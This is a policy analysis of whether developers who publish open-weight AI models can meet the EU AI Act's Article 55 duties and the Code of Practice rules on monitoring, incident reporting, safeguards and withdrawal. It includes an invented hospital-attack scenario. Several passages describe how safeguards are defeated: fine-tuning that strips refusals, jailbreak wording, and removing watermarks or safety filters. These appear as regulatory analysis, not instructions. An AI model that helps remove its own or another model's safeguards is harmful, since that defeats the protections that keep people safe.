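# Can developers that publish model weights meet the safety duties in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI?

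## Open-weight release and the EU rules for the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Some of these developers offer hosted models, which users can reach only through servers run by the developer or its partners. Others release open-weight models, which they publish as files that anyone can download, run and alter. The safety duties continue after release in both cases, but a developer that has published its model has far fewer ways to meet those duties, and whether it can meet them at all is disputed.

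### What a developer gives up by publishing

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The weights store what the model learned, including any tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The architecture is a fairly short description of how to combine the weights with an input to compute an output. Someone who has both can run the model on their own or rented hardware without contacting the developer. They can also train it further on data they choose (fine-tuning), compress it, merge it with another model, and share the result.

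Users can reach a hosted model only through the developer's servers, so the developer can log prompts and answers, screen them with a separate filter, and detect and close accounts that keep rephrasing the same suspicious question. If someone finds a wording that defeats the safeguards, the developer can repair the model or the filter for every user. In the worst case, it can switch the model off.

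None of these measures works on a downloaded copy. The developer cannot see the model's inputs or outputs, and it has no user account to close. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to download it, and removing the files from a website does not delete existing copies. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer can enforce it only after learning of the misuse.

In practice, many developers, including Mistral and DeepSeek, both publish weights and run their own services. They have the same powers over traffic on their own servers as any other host. Cloud companies also host published models and can see their customers' traffic, but the developer can't unless a contract gives it access. The argument is therefore about copies that run outside the developer's own servers, and nobody can count those copies.

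### How a model comes to be in the systemic-risk class

The Act's top class is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as having an equivalent capability or impact. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a computer). The Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure.

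A common rule of thumb gives a feel for it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations,

which is well over the line. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data takes about 6.3 × 10^24 and falls under it. The official count is somewhat broader. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission includes later fine-tuning and the computation spent on generating private training data. It leaves out the cost of training a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one, so a distilled model can be quite capable and still stay below the threshold. The presumption does not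 apply to such a model, but it still belongs to the class if its capabilities do in fact match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold, or will foreseeably cross it, must notify the European Commission within two weeks, which can mean before training has finished. In the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This argument has some chance of succeeding for a developer that trails the leaders, because the Commission's standard for "most advanced" changes as the field advances. But the developer bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission also does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the class, even if the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

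The number of companies this covers is uncertain. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) cited a count of 25 models above the threshold in February 2025, including Mistral Large 2, whose weights Mistral had published. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers these models, wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one.

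Under the Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it and places it on the EU market, whether for money or free of charge. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market, and the provider is the developer, not the company that runs the repository. This also applies to developers based outside the EU. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU from the model's distribution and use, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider on the European Commission's reading.

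### What Article 55 requires, and why open source is no exemption

Providers in this class have four duties on top of those for general-purpose models at large. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets them out, a provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
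- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Publishing the weights affects these four duties unevenly. A developer can still test the model before release, and published weights, if anything, make it easier for outsiders to run their own tests. Cybersecurity is largely meant to prevent theft, and little is left to steal once the weights are public. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code's security controls as applying until public release or decommissioning. Publication mainly complicates the middle two duties, because risks from "use" and incidents both arise wherever copies of the model are used.

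The duties also have no end date. The European Commission holds that a model's lifecycle starts with the main training run and extends through its availability and use, and that the provider must assess and mitigate risk continuously throughout. The measures should be proportionate to the systemic risks. On this reading, a developer's duties do not shrink when it gives up the control it needs to perform them.

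EU lawmakers have written a more flexible rule elsewhere. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and, among other things, banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A recital (an explanatory passage before the articles) suggests that providers "retaining effective control", for instance through a web interface, could follow up and report misuse. It adds that corrective measures need only be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives open-source release as the example. Article 55 has no such wording. A developer could cite the recital by analogy, but a regulator could answer that lawmakers could have included the same allowance in Article 55 and did not.

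The Act's exemption for open-source models is limited and does not cover Article 55. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping a technical file for the authorities and from supplying information to companies that build on the model. Under a companion rule, those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission reasons that open models help research and innovation, and are already transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. That justifies waiving paperwork about transparency, but has no bearing on whether somebody can misuse the model.

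The paperwork exemption does not cover the top class of models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". Providers of these models therefore have the same duties however free or restrictive their licence is. The long dispute over what counts as "open source" matters only below the threshold, where a model loses the exemption if its licence permits only research use or requires companies with very many users to make a separate agreement.

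### When someone else changes the model

Others usually modify an open-weight model after its release. The duties in Article 55 could in principle pass to a downstream modifier, someone who fine-tunes or otherwise changes a model that another developer released, but the Act does not say when. According to the European Commission, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original is in the systemic-risk class and the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

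These amounts are far larger than a small team would normally use for fine-tuning. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning all of its weights on 100 million tokens, a substantial job for a small team, takes about 2.4 × 10^20 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of that. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test and calls it primarily forward-looking. A modifier who meets it must notify the Commission and takes on the duties of Article 55 for the new model.

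The criterion's weakness is that computation tracks capability better than danger. Adding broad new abilities to a model tends to take a lot of computation. Removing its refusals may take little, and could change the systemic risk a great deal while staying far below the one-third threshold. Since the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider under the general standard. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third threshold.

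The Commission moves the duty to whoever makes a large modification because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will alter the risk. It seems to follow that the original provider should foresee small modifications and allow for them in its own assessment before release. The guidelines do not spell this out, but otherwise nobody would have the duty for small modifications.

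The European Commission notes that who controls the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model through the host's own interface without giving them the weights. The same fine-tuning might therefore count as the developer's work if the model is hosted, but as the user's if the user has downloaded the weights.

### The Code, the dates and the fines

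Article 55 is short and contains hardly any detail on how to comply. That detail is in the Safety and Security chapter (hereafter "the Code") of the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The chapter's chairs call it a "voluntary tool". A provider that signs it (a Signatory) can show compliance with the Act by following it. Some publishers of weights have signed and others have refused.

A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has the same duties. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. A developer that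 refuses the Code is therefore likely to be judged against it anyway. Signing does not guarantee compliance either, because only a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of conformity, and the Code is a stopgap until one exists.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

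The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, and it promised to treat Signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards, order a recall and impose fines. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. Copies of some of those models have been on other people's machines for years. The Commission has said it will not require retraining to undo past choices about training data where that is impossible or disproportionate, but it has made no similar concession for old copies under Article 55.

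The Omnibus did not change this timetable. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those the Act lists for sensitive uses, until December 2027 and August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight main changes. They give wider powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but do not set a new date for those models.

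The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed sum is higher, so smaller developers risk losing a larger share of their turnover, up to 15% for one with €100 million. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, and must take commitments under the Code into account. The Commission may also request a recall and fine a provider that fails to comply. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page within minutes, but it cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. No court has yet decided whether publishing the weights with this knowledge would count as negligence.

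One question is whether a developer that publishes weights can meet duties that continue once the model is in use, and what it can use in place of the control it gave up. The other, which is more about reputation than law, is why these developers often score badly when outside groups assess them against requirements like the Code's, as some now do. The low scores may reflect weaker safety, or tests that assume the developer runs the model on its own servers.

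## What the Code asks for in monitoring and incident reporting

The Code has ten commitments, most of which are divided into numbered measures. Measure 3.5 covers post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model after release, and Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. They have no exception for open-weight models, but they don't require a developer to read what its users type. Whether a developer that publishes weights can comply depends largely on how one interprets the qualifying words in both.

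### What monitoring must achieve

Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a Signatory must carry out "appropriate" monitoring to judge whether the model's risks may have become unacceptable by its own criteria, and whether its Model Report (the document in which it justified the release to the AI Office) needs an update. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a token effort would not be enough. Monitoring should also help the Signatory forecast when its models will reach higher levels of risk, but the Code requires only "best efforts" for this, a qualifier it does not apply to the main duty.

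The monitoring must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, and about what its surroundings allow it to do. It must also "take into account" eleven methods that the Code lists as examples. The list ends in "and/or", so a Signatory has to consider each method but may leave some out or use others. A developer that logs no inputs because it has none to log does not breach Measure 3.5 for that reason alone, but it would still have to show that its other methods gather enough information.

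### The eleven example methods

Eight of the methods need no access to users' traffic:

- collecting feedback from end users;
- providing reporting channels, which may be anonymous;
- providing incident reporting forms;
- paying bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find faults;
- setting up community-run evaluations and public leaderboards;
- talking often with the people the model affects;
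- watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use;
- supporting outside research on the model.

A developer that publishes weights can do all of these, and research may be easier because outsiders can examine the model without an account. The developer can also learn something from the sites that distribute models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) combined weekly download counts from Hugging Face, a site where many developers publish their models, with data on which models derive from which. The researchers had internal data that excluded duplicate downloads, and the public counts are less precise. Both counts show how far a model has spread through one site, but not what people do with it.

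Other companies hold more informative data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that sites offering models for download can count downloads, and companies that run models for customers can count queries or users. It suggests that both publish periodic reports. A developer could also ask these companies for their data directly. One of the Code's recitals mentions agreements to share information with licensees and with companies that build on the model.

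These methods depend on people volunteering information or leaving public traces. They should work reasonably well for faults that annoy honest users, but attackers won't report their own misuse. Malware is a better source because it can turn up without its maker's cooperation, though it seldom shows which model helped to write it. The number of users also makes monitoring harder. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports more than 3 million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

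Another listed method is to collect information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and the incidents that follow. The developer of a hosted model can find breaches in its own logs, but the publisher of an open-weight model mostly has to rely on complaints, press reports and court cases. The publisher can at least record who accepted the restrictions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open-weight models, describes a download page that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy. The developer could use these records to warn users about a fault, but they do not show what those users do with the model, and they leave out anyone who gets a copy from one of them.

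Logging is the method open-weight developers are least able to use. The Code describes it as privacy-preserving logging and analysis of the model's inputs and outputs, with the help of watermarks, metadata or similar techniques. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer see its inputs and outputs. After that, only a mark that stays in the model or its output can help. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. A fingerprint is a feature of the model that lets its developer recognise modified versions, such as an odd answer to a secret question.

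Both are harder to maintain in open-weight models than in hosted ones, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A user can avoid a watermark added by the software that runs the model by switching to different software, and further training may weaken a mark stored in the weights. Even a mark that survives can only identify the model, not show the developer what the user asked.

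The last method is to monitor aspects of a model that outsiders cannot see. The Code's example is hidden chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer and that their hosts keep from users. The Code limits this example to models whose parameters are not publicly available for download. This limit makes sense because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. It also shows that the drafters had open-weight models in mind when they wrote the list. Yet they did not limit logging to hosted models in the same way.

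### The developer's own products and outside testers

A Signatory that offers or uses AI systems built on its own model must monitor the model in those systems. The Code states this as a requirement, not as an example. It matters for the many developers that publish weights and also run a chatbot or a paid service, because they have logs for that part of the model's use.

Developers that also host their model can learn something about downloaded copies from the hosted service's logs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends studying abuse of comparable hosted systems, checking publicly hosted derivatives, and sharing warnings between companies, but it acknowledges that these measures still leave a gap in monitoring. A new wording that gets past the hosted model's refusals will probably also work on a downloaded copy. But people who want to hide what they are doing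 have a reason to prefer the downloaded copy, so a low rate of abuse on the developer's service is weak evidence of a low rate elsewhere. A developer with no hosted service doesn't have even this indirect evidence.

Measure 3.5 also requires Signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators adequate free access to the model. This access must include the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse. Models are exempt if they are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions for a safe reference model. Publishing the weights is one way to comply with this requirement, because the Code lists public download of the parameters among the acceptable ways to give access.

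Publishing the weights may not be enough by itself, though. Most published models have had some training to refuse, and if the company has a helpful-only version, publishing the ordinary one does not give evaluators access to it. Cost is also a problem. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of ten 80-gigabyte processors before the model had done any work. A university group could download the model for free but would have to pay to run it, so it might reasonably say that it lacks "adequate free access" unless the developer also lends it hardware.

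### When monitoring ends

The European Commission's glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting "until the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". For a hosted model, use more or less ends at retirement, because nobody can use the model once the servers stop. But if the definition is read literally, the publisher of an open-weight model could delete its download page and no longer have to monitor the model, although every existing copy would still work.

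The glossary leaves it unclear whether a model counts as retired if other people keep distributing it. The developer could argue that it does, because the developer no longer supplies it. A regulator could reply that, if the licence allows redistribution, the model is still on the market with the developer's permission. The regulator could also cite the recital under which Signatories agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose. The developer's literal reading of the glossary seems more natural to me, but it would end the duty while the risk continues.

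The duty to report incidents probably lasts longer. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle". The Commission considers the model's use part of that lifecycle, and the glossary's definition of use includes use "by the Signatory or other actors". So a developer that withdrew a model in 2027 could still have to report a serious incident involving an old copy in 2029.

### What counts as a serious incident, and how a developer must look for one

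The AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code's reporting deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that the Act's definition excludes many harms that people would commonly consider serious. Even developers of hosted models face some uncertainty. The law does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted when reporting on a case where OpenAI had filed no formal report.

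Measure 9.1 covers how Signatories find out about incidents. They must consider the example methods from Measure 3.5. They must also review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and make it easier for users, downstream modifiers and others to report incidents by telling them about any direct reporting channels. A developer can do all of this without logs. The wording on outside sources is stricter than in Measure 3.5, because Signatories "will" review them but only have to consider the example methods.

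According to one of the recitals, the work must start early because information about the events leading up to an incident is often dispersed, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the Signatory hears of it. A developer that hosts its model can address this by keeping its logs longer. For downloaded copies, the developer never had the information, so it can only prepare a way for others to send it.

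### What the reports must contain

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information, which Signatories must supply "to the best of their knowledge". Seven belong in the initial report:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and its victims;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the material that shows the model's involvement;
6. the Signatory's response;
7. any action it recommends to the authorities.

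Later reports add a root-cause analysis and any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

A developer without logs can learn the dates, the harm and much of the chain of events from the victim, the police or the press. It can describe its response and recommendations itself. The recommendations matter somewhat because the Act leaves the regulatory response to incidents involving these models to the Commission's discretion, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains. Identifying the model is harder if the only evidence is malware or a forged document.

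Such a developer is least likely to be able to complete the root-cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that produced them, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards. For a downloaded copy, the inputs and outputs exist only on the user's machine, if the user kept them at all. Near misses are nearly as difficult, because a typical one is an attempt that the model refused or a filter blocked, and only whoever runs the model is likely to see it.

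The deadline for the initial report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law.

Each period starts when the Signatory becomes "aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". For high-risk systems, the period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident itself, according to the European Commission's draft guidance, which expressly excludes general-purpose models. A developer that reads about an attack in the newspaper is aware of the incident but may not know that its model was involved.

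The Code requires a Signatory to report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm, even if it is not certain. It is less clear whether suspecting that the model was involved at all starts the reporting period, since the deadline refers to awareness of involvement. Under a purposive reading, a reasonable suspicion would start it, because otherwise a developer could wait for proof that might never come.

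While an incident remains unresolved, the Signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution. Under Measure 9.4, the Signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, expresses surprise that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

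### An invented case: a disrupted hospital network

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital group's network and write software that encrypts its files. The hospitals cancel operations and learn by the next morning that several months of patient records cannot be recovered. The Commission's draft guidance lists patient data that cannot be reliably restored as an example of irreversible disruption. That guidance was not written for general-purpose AI models, but if the AI Office took the same view, the two-day reporting deadline would apply. If the records could be recovered, the incident would still count as a cyberattack, which has a five-day deadline.

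In one version of the case, the attacker uses a hosted model through an ordinary account. In the other, the attacker uses a downloaded copy that a stranger fine-tuned to stop refusing requests and then shared online. The fine-tuning was far too small to make the stranger a provider under the Commission's guidelines. The Code's glossary counts fine-tuned versions as part of a model and doesn't say who must have made them, so the original developer should assume that this copy counts as its model.

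| Day | Hosted model | Downloaded, fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack happens. The attacker's prompts and the model's answers are in the developer's logs. | The attack happens. The prompts and answers are on a server that the attacker rents. |
| 1 | Staff read the news, search the logs for the hospitals' names and find the account. They close it and save the records. The clock starts. | Staff read the same news, which does not mention an AI model. The clock does not start. |
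| 3 | The initial report is due. | Nothing is due. |
| 20 | The developer is testing a new filter against the saved prompts. | A security company publishes its analysis of the attacker's server and names the fine-tuned model. Staff read it that day, and the clock starts. |
| 22 | No report is due. | The initial report is due. |
| 31 | The first four-weekly update is due. | No report is due. |
| 40 | The new filter is in place for all users, and the developer considers the incident resolved. | The developer has tested the fine-tuned model and asked the site that hosts it to take it down. |
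| 50 | No report is due. | The first four-weekly update is due. |
| 100 | The final report is due. | Updates continue every four weeks unless the incident counts as resolved. |

The developer of the hosted model can write a full root-cause analysis because it knows what the attacker asked, which requests the model refused and which wording got past the refusals. The developer of the downloaded model can write only part of one. It can test the fine-tuned version and establish that the refusals are gone, which is a circumvention of its safeguards. It can quote the attacker's prompts only if they were still on the server and the investigators agree to share them.

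Both cases assume favourable circumstances. A developer that hosts its model might miss an attacker who never typed a hospital's name or who spread the work over many accounts. In the downloaded case, if the attacker had wiped the server, no security company would have identified the model and no report would have been due.

The hospitals would not necessarily close that gap. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that Article 55 requires only the provider of the model to report, not the organisations that use it. Hospitals may have to notify the authorities of the attack under the EU's general cybersecurity law, but the model's developer might not hear of it if nobody yet suspects the model.

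The incident may also be hard to close. Under the glossary, an incident is resolved once the Signatory has taken steps to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the connected systemic risks. The phrase "if possible" applies only to repairing the harm. A developer could say it has mitigated the risk by having the fine-tuned version taken down and training its next model differently. If the AI Office replied that the same copy was still circulating, the developer would have to submit thirteen updates a year with little new to report.

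### Can a developer without logs meet the duty?

There is a good argument that it can, because the Code adjusts the duty to what the developer knows. Signatories report to the best of their knowledge, add information to later reports "as available", and devote resources in proportion to the severity of the incident and the "degree of involvement of their model". If they do not yet have some of the information, they say so in the report. act legal's summary describes the duty as reporting what is known, "not to know the unknowable immediately". Recital 115 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, likewise refers to "any relevant information" rather than a complete account.

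The word "immediately" points to a weakness in this argument. The Code's provision on missing information covers what Signatories do not "yet" have, which suggests that the drafters expected the information to arrive later, but information about a downloaded copy may never arrive. A strict regulator could say that the Code excuses late information but not information that never arrives, especially as the final report must cover everything that Measure 9.2 requires.

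The more lenient reading is still the better one. Measure 9.2 requires all nine items only to the best of the Signatory's knowledge, and the final report refers back to that measure. General principles of EU law also support this reading. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets another part of the Code by its wording, context and purpose, and also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect. It would hardly be proportionate to penalise a developer for omitting prompts it never received and cannot obtain.

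### Does the clock reward developers for seeing little?

The reporting deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that learns of fewer incidents has fewer reports to file. If two developers' models each contribute to ten serious incidents in a year, the one that runs its model on its own servers might discover eight, while the one that publishes its weights might discover two. The first would file eight initial reports, each followed by updates and perhaps by questions from the AI Office. The second would file two, and anyone who compared the totals might wrongly conclude that its model was four times safer.

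Developers that host their models have the same incentive, and could act on it by deleting their logs sooner or searching them less. But a regulator can see that choice and criticise it as inappropriate monitoring. A developer that publishes weights can say that it has no logs to search. Publishing the weights was also a choice, but the Code allows it, and nothing in Commitment 9 treats it as a failure to monitor.

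The duty to search outside sources is the main safeguard against this. A Signatory that never reads police reports, incident databases or research on its own model breaches Measure 9.1, whether or not any deadline has started. In the hospital case, a developer that overlooked the security company's analysis for two months could not defend itself merely by saying it had been unaware. The recital on early preparation supports this interpretation, and so does *effet utile*, because a reporting duty would have very little effect if a developer could avoid it by not reading the news.

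The AI Office can check whether a developer has looked for incidents. Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so the Office could ask which sources a developer reviews and how often. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Regulators can ask such questions even if the developer has not started the clock on a reporting deadline.

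The Code does not specify how often or how thoroughly a Signatory must search, and its deadlines run from when the Signatory becomes aware, not from when it should have become aware. A regulator could therefore fault a careless developer for searching poorly but would find it harder to show that its report was late. More importantly, a search can find only what someone else has discovered and published. If no investigator connects the hospital attack to the model, even a diligent developer will find nothing.

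The incentive exists, but the search duty considerably reduces it for incidents that become public. For other incidents, hosts, victims and investigators hold the evidence, and the Code gives the developer no power to obtain it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how these parties should share responsibility for monitoring when the signs of an incident are scattered.

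### Does the Code let developers concentrate on safeguards before release?

In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write that because open-weight models are difficult to monitor after deployment, the Code "instead encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards", clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks. If they were right, a developer could make up for weak monitoring by taking these measures.

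The final text has no such passage. It requires safeguards that take account of how the developer releases the model, and it lists the release strategy among the possible sources of risk, but it does not present these as a substitute for monitoring. Measure 1.2 requires every Signatory to conduct post-market monitoring and take serious incidents into account along the entire model lifecycle. By contrast, the Code explicitly says that the security measures in Commitment 6 apply only until the parameters are publicly available for download. An overview of the chapter by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes monitoring and incident tracking as continuing duties and mentions no separate requirements for open-weight developers.

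Özcan and colleagues argue in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) that every step before release matters more when the developer can't monitor use or withdraw access afterwards. This is sensible advice, and good safeguards could also mean fewer incidents to report. But a Signatory that relied on safeguards alone, with nobody reading the incident databases, would still breach Measure 9.1.

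## What the Code asks for in safeguards, withdrawal and release decisions

Commitments 4 and 5 of the Code require a Signatory to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, add safeguards if they are not, and take the model off the market if the safeguards later prove too weak. A developer can do little to withdraw a model once its weights are public, so preventing harm from an open-weight model depends almost entirely on the decision to release it.

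### Relief or a stricter test?

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The European Commission's examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks, which remove a model's refusals, and jailbreaking, which uses prompts worded to get past them. Signatories must choose their safeguards "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The Code does not specify whether publishing the weights should lower or raise the standard.

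An open-weight developer cannot screen outputs or close accounts, so it could read the phrase to mean that a regulator taking its release strategy into account might expect less of it. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In the opening principles of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs wrote that commitments "may need to be adapted" to the tools providers have when they release weights freely. The draft's monitoring measure used almost the same phrase about release strategy and excused developers from logging that was not feasible for them.

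On the opposite reading, a developer that publishes weights would need a stronger safeguard or a less dangerous model, because a safeguard that is robust enough on a server may be far too weak in a download. Someone attacking a hosted model works through an account, leaves a record and can usually change only the prompt, while someone with a downloaded copy can make as many private attempts as they like and change the model itself.

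The stricter reading fits the Code better. Under recital (i), Signatories interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It would be odd if that rule lowered the standard for publishing weights, the release strategy that exposes safeguards to the most pressure. Commitment 5 also requires safeguards to "ensure" that the risks are acceptable, so "sufficiently robust" means robust enough to achieve that result, whatever tools the developer has. The recital on proportionality matches measures to the size of the risk, and the Code makes separate allowances for small companies but none for companies that publish weights. The chairs' principle about freely released weights is missing from the final chapter. And if publishing weights excused a developer from resisting fine-tuning attacks, the Code's example of those attacks would apply mostly to hosts that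 sell fine-tuning as a service, and it seems strange to single them out.

The lenient reading is still right that developers can choose which safeguards to use. The Code lists eight as examples, and a developer does not breach Measure 5.1 merely because it has no output filter. The stricter test is also not very demanding for a weaker model. If a model could not give much help with a weapon even after someone had removed its refusals, its risk does not depend on them, and fragile refusals may be enough. The test becomes hard to pass when the case for release depends on safeguards that users can remove.

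### Which safeguards survive publication

The eight examples fare very differently once other people run the model.

| Example in Measure 5.1 | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Survives, because the model never learned the material, but others can try to teach it afterwards. |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Stops on other people's copies unless they choose to run a filter. |
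| Training the model to refuse | Travels with the weights, but further training can weaken or remove it. |
| Staging access | Works until publication, then ends. |
| Offering tools that help others reduce the risk | Survives wherever people choose to use the tools. |
| High-assurance quantitative guarantees about behaviour | A guarantee about the original weights does not cover altered ones. |
| Identification, protocols and incident monitoring for AI agents | Users can strip an identifier from their copy, though online services could turn away agents without one. |
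| Emerging techniques, such as making a model's reasoning transparent | Depends on the technique. Readable reasoning helps whoever runs the copy, who may be the attacker. |

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* advises developers to focus on measures that take effect before release or continue to work in distributed copies. These are mainly data filtering, refusal training and safety tools that others can run with the model. If a developer publishes a filter alongside its model, a company building a customer service product will probably use it, but an attacker will leave it off. Such tools therefore reduce accidents and careless deployment much more than deliberate misuse.

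Data filtering looks the most robust of these, though experiments must determine how much retraining it takes to undo. Its main drawback is that the developer has to filter before the main training run, when it can only estimate how capable the model will be. If tests just before release reveal a dangerous ability, the developer must train again at great cost, rely on a weaker safeguard or keep the weights private. Filtering can also remove knowledge that honest users want. One of the Code's recitals encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly harming a model's use in medicine, and acknowledges that such precision takes more effort.

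### What withdrawal can achieve

Measure 4.2 allows a Signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the Signatory must ensure that they "are and will remain acceptable" before it proceeds. As necessary, it must keep the model off the market, restrict it (for instance by changing the licence), withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks.

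The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall aims to get it back from the organisations using it or disable it.

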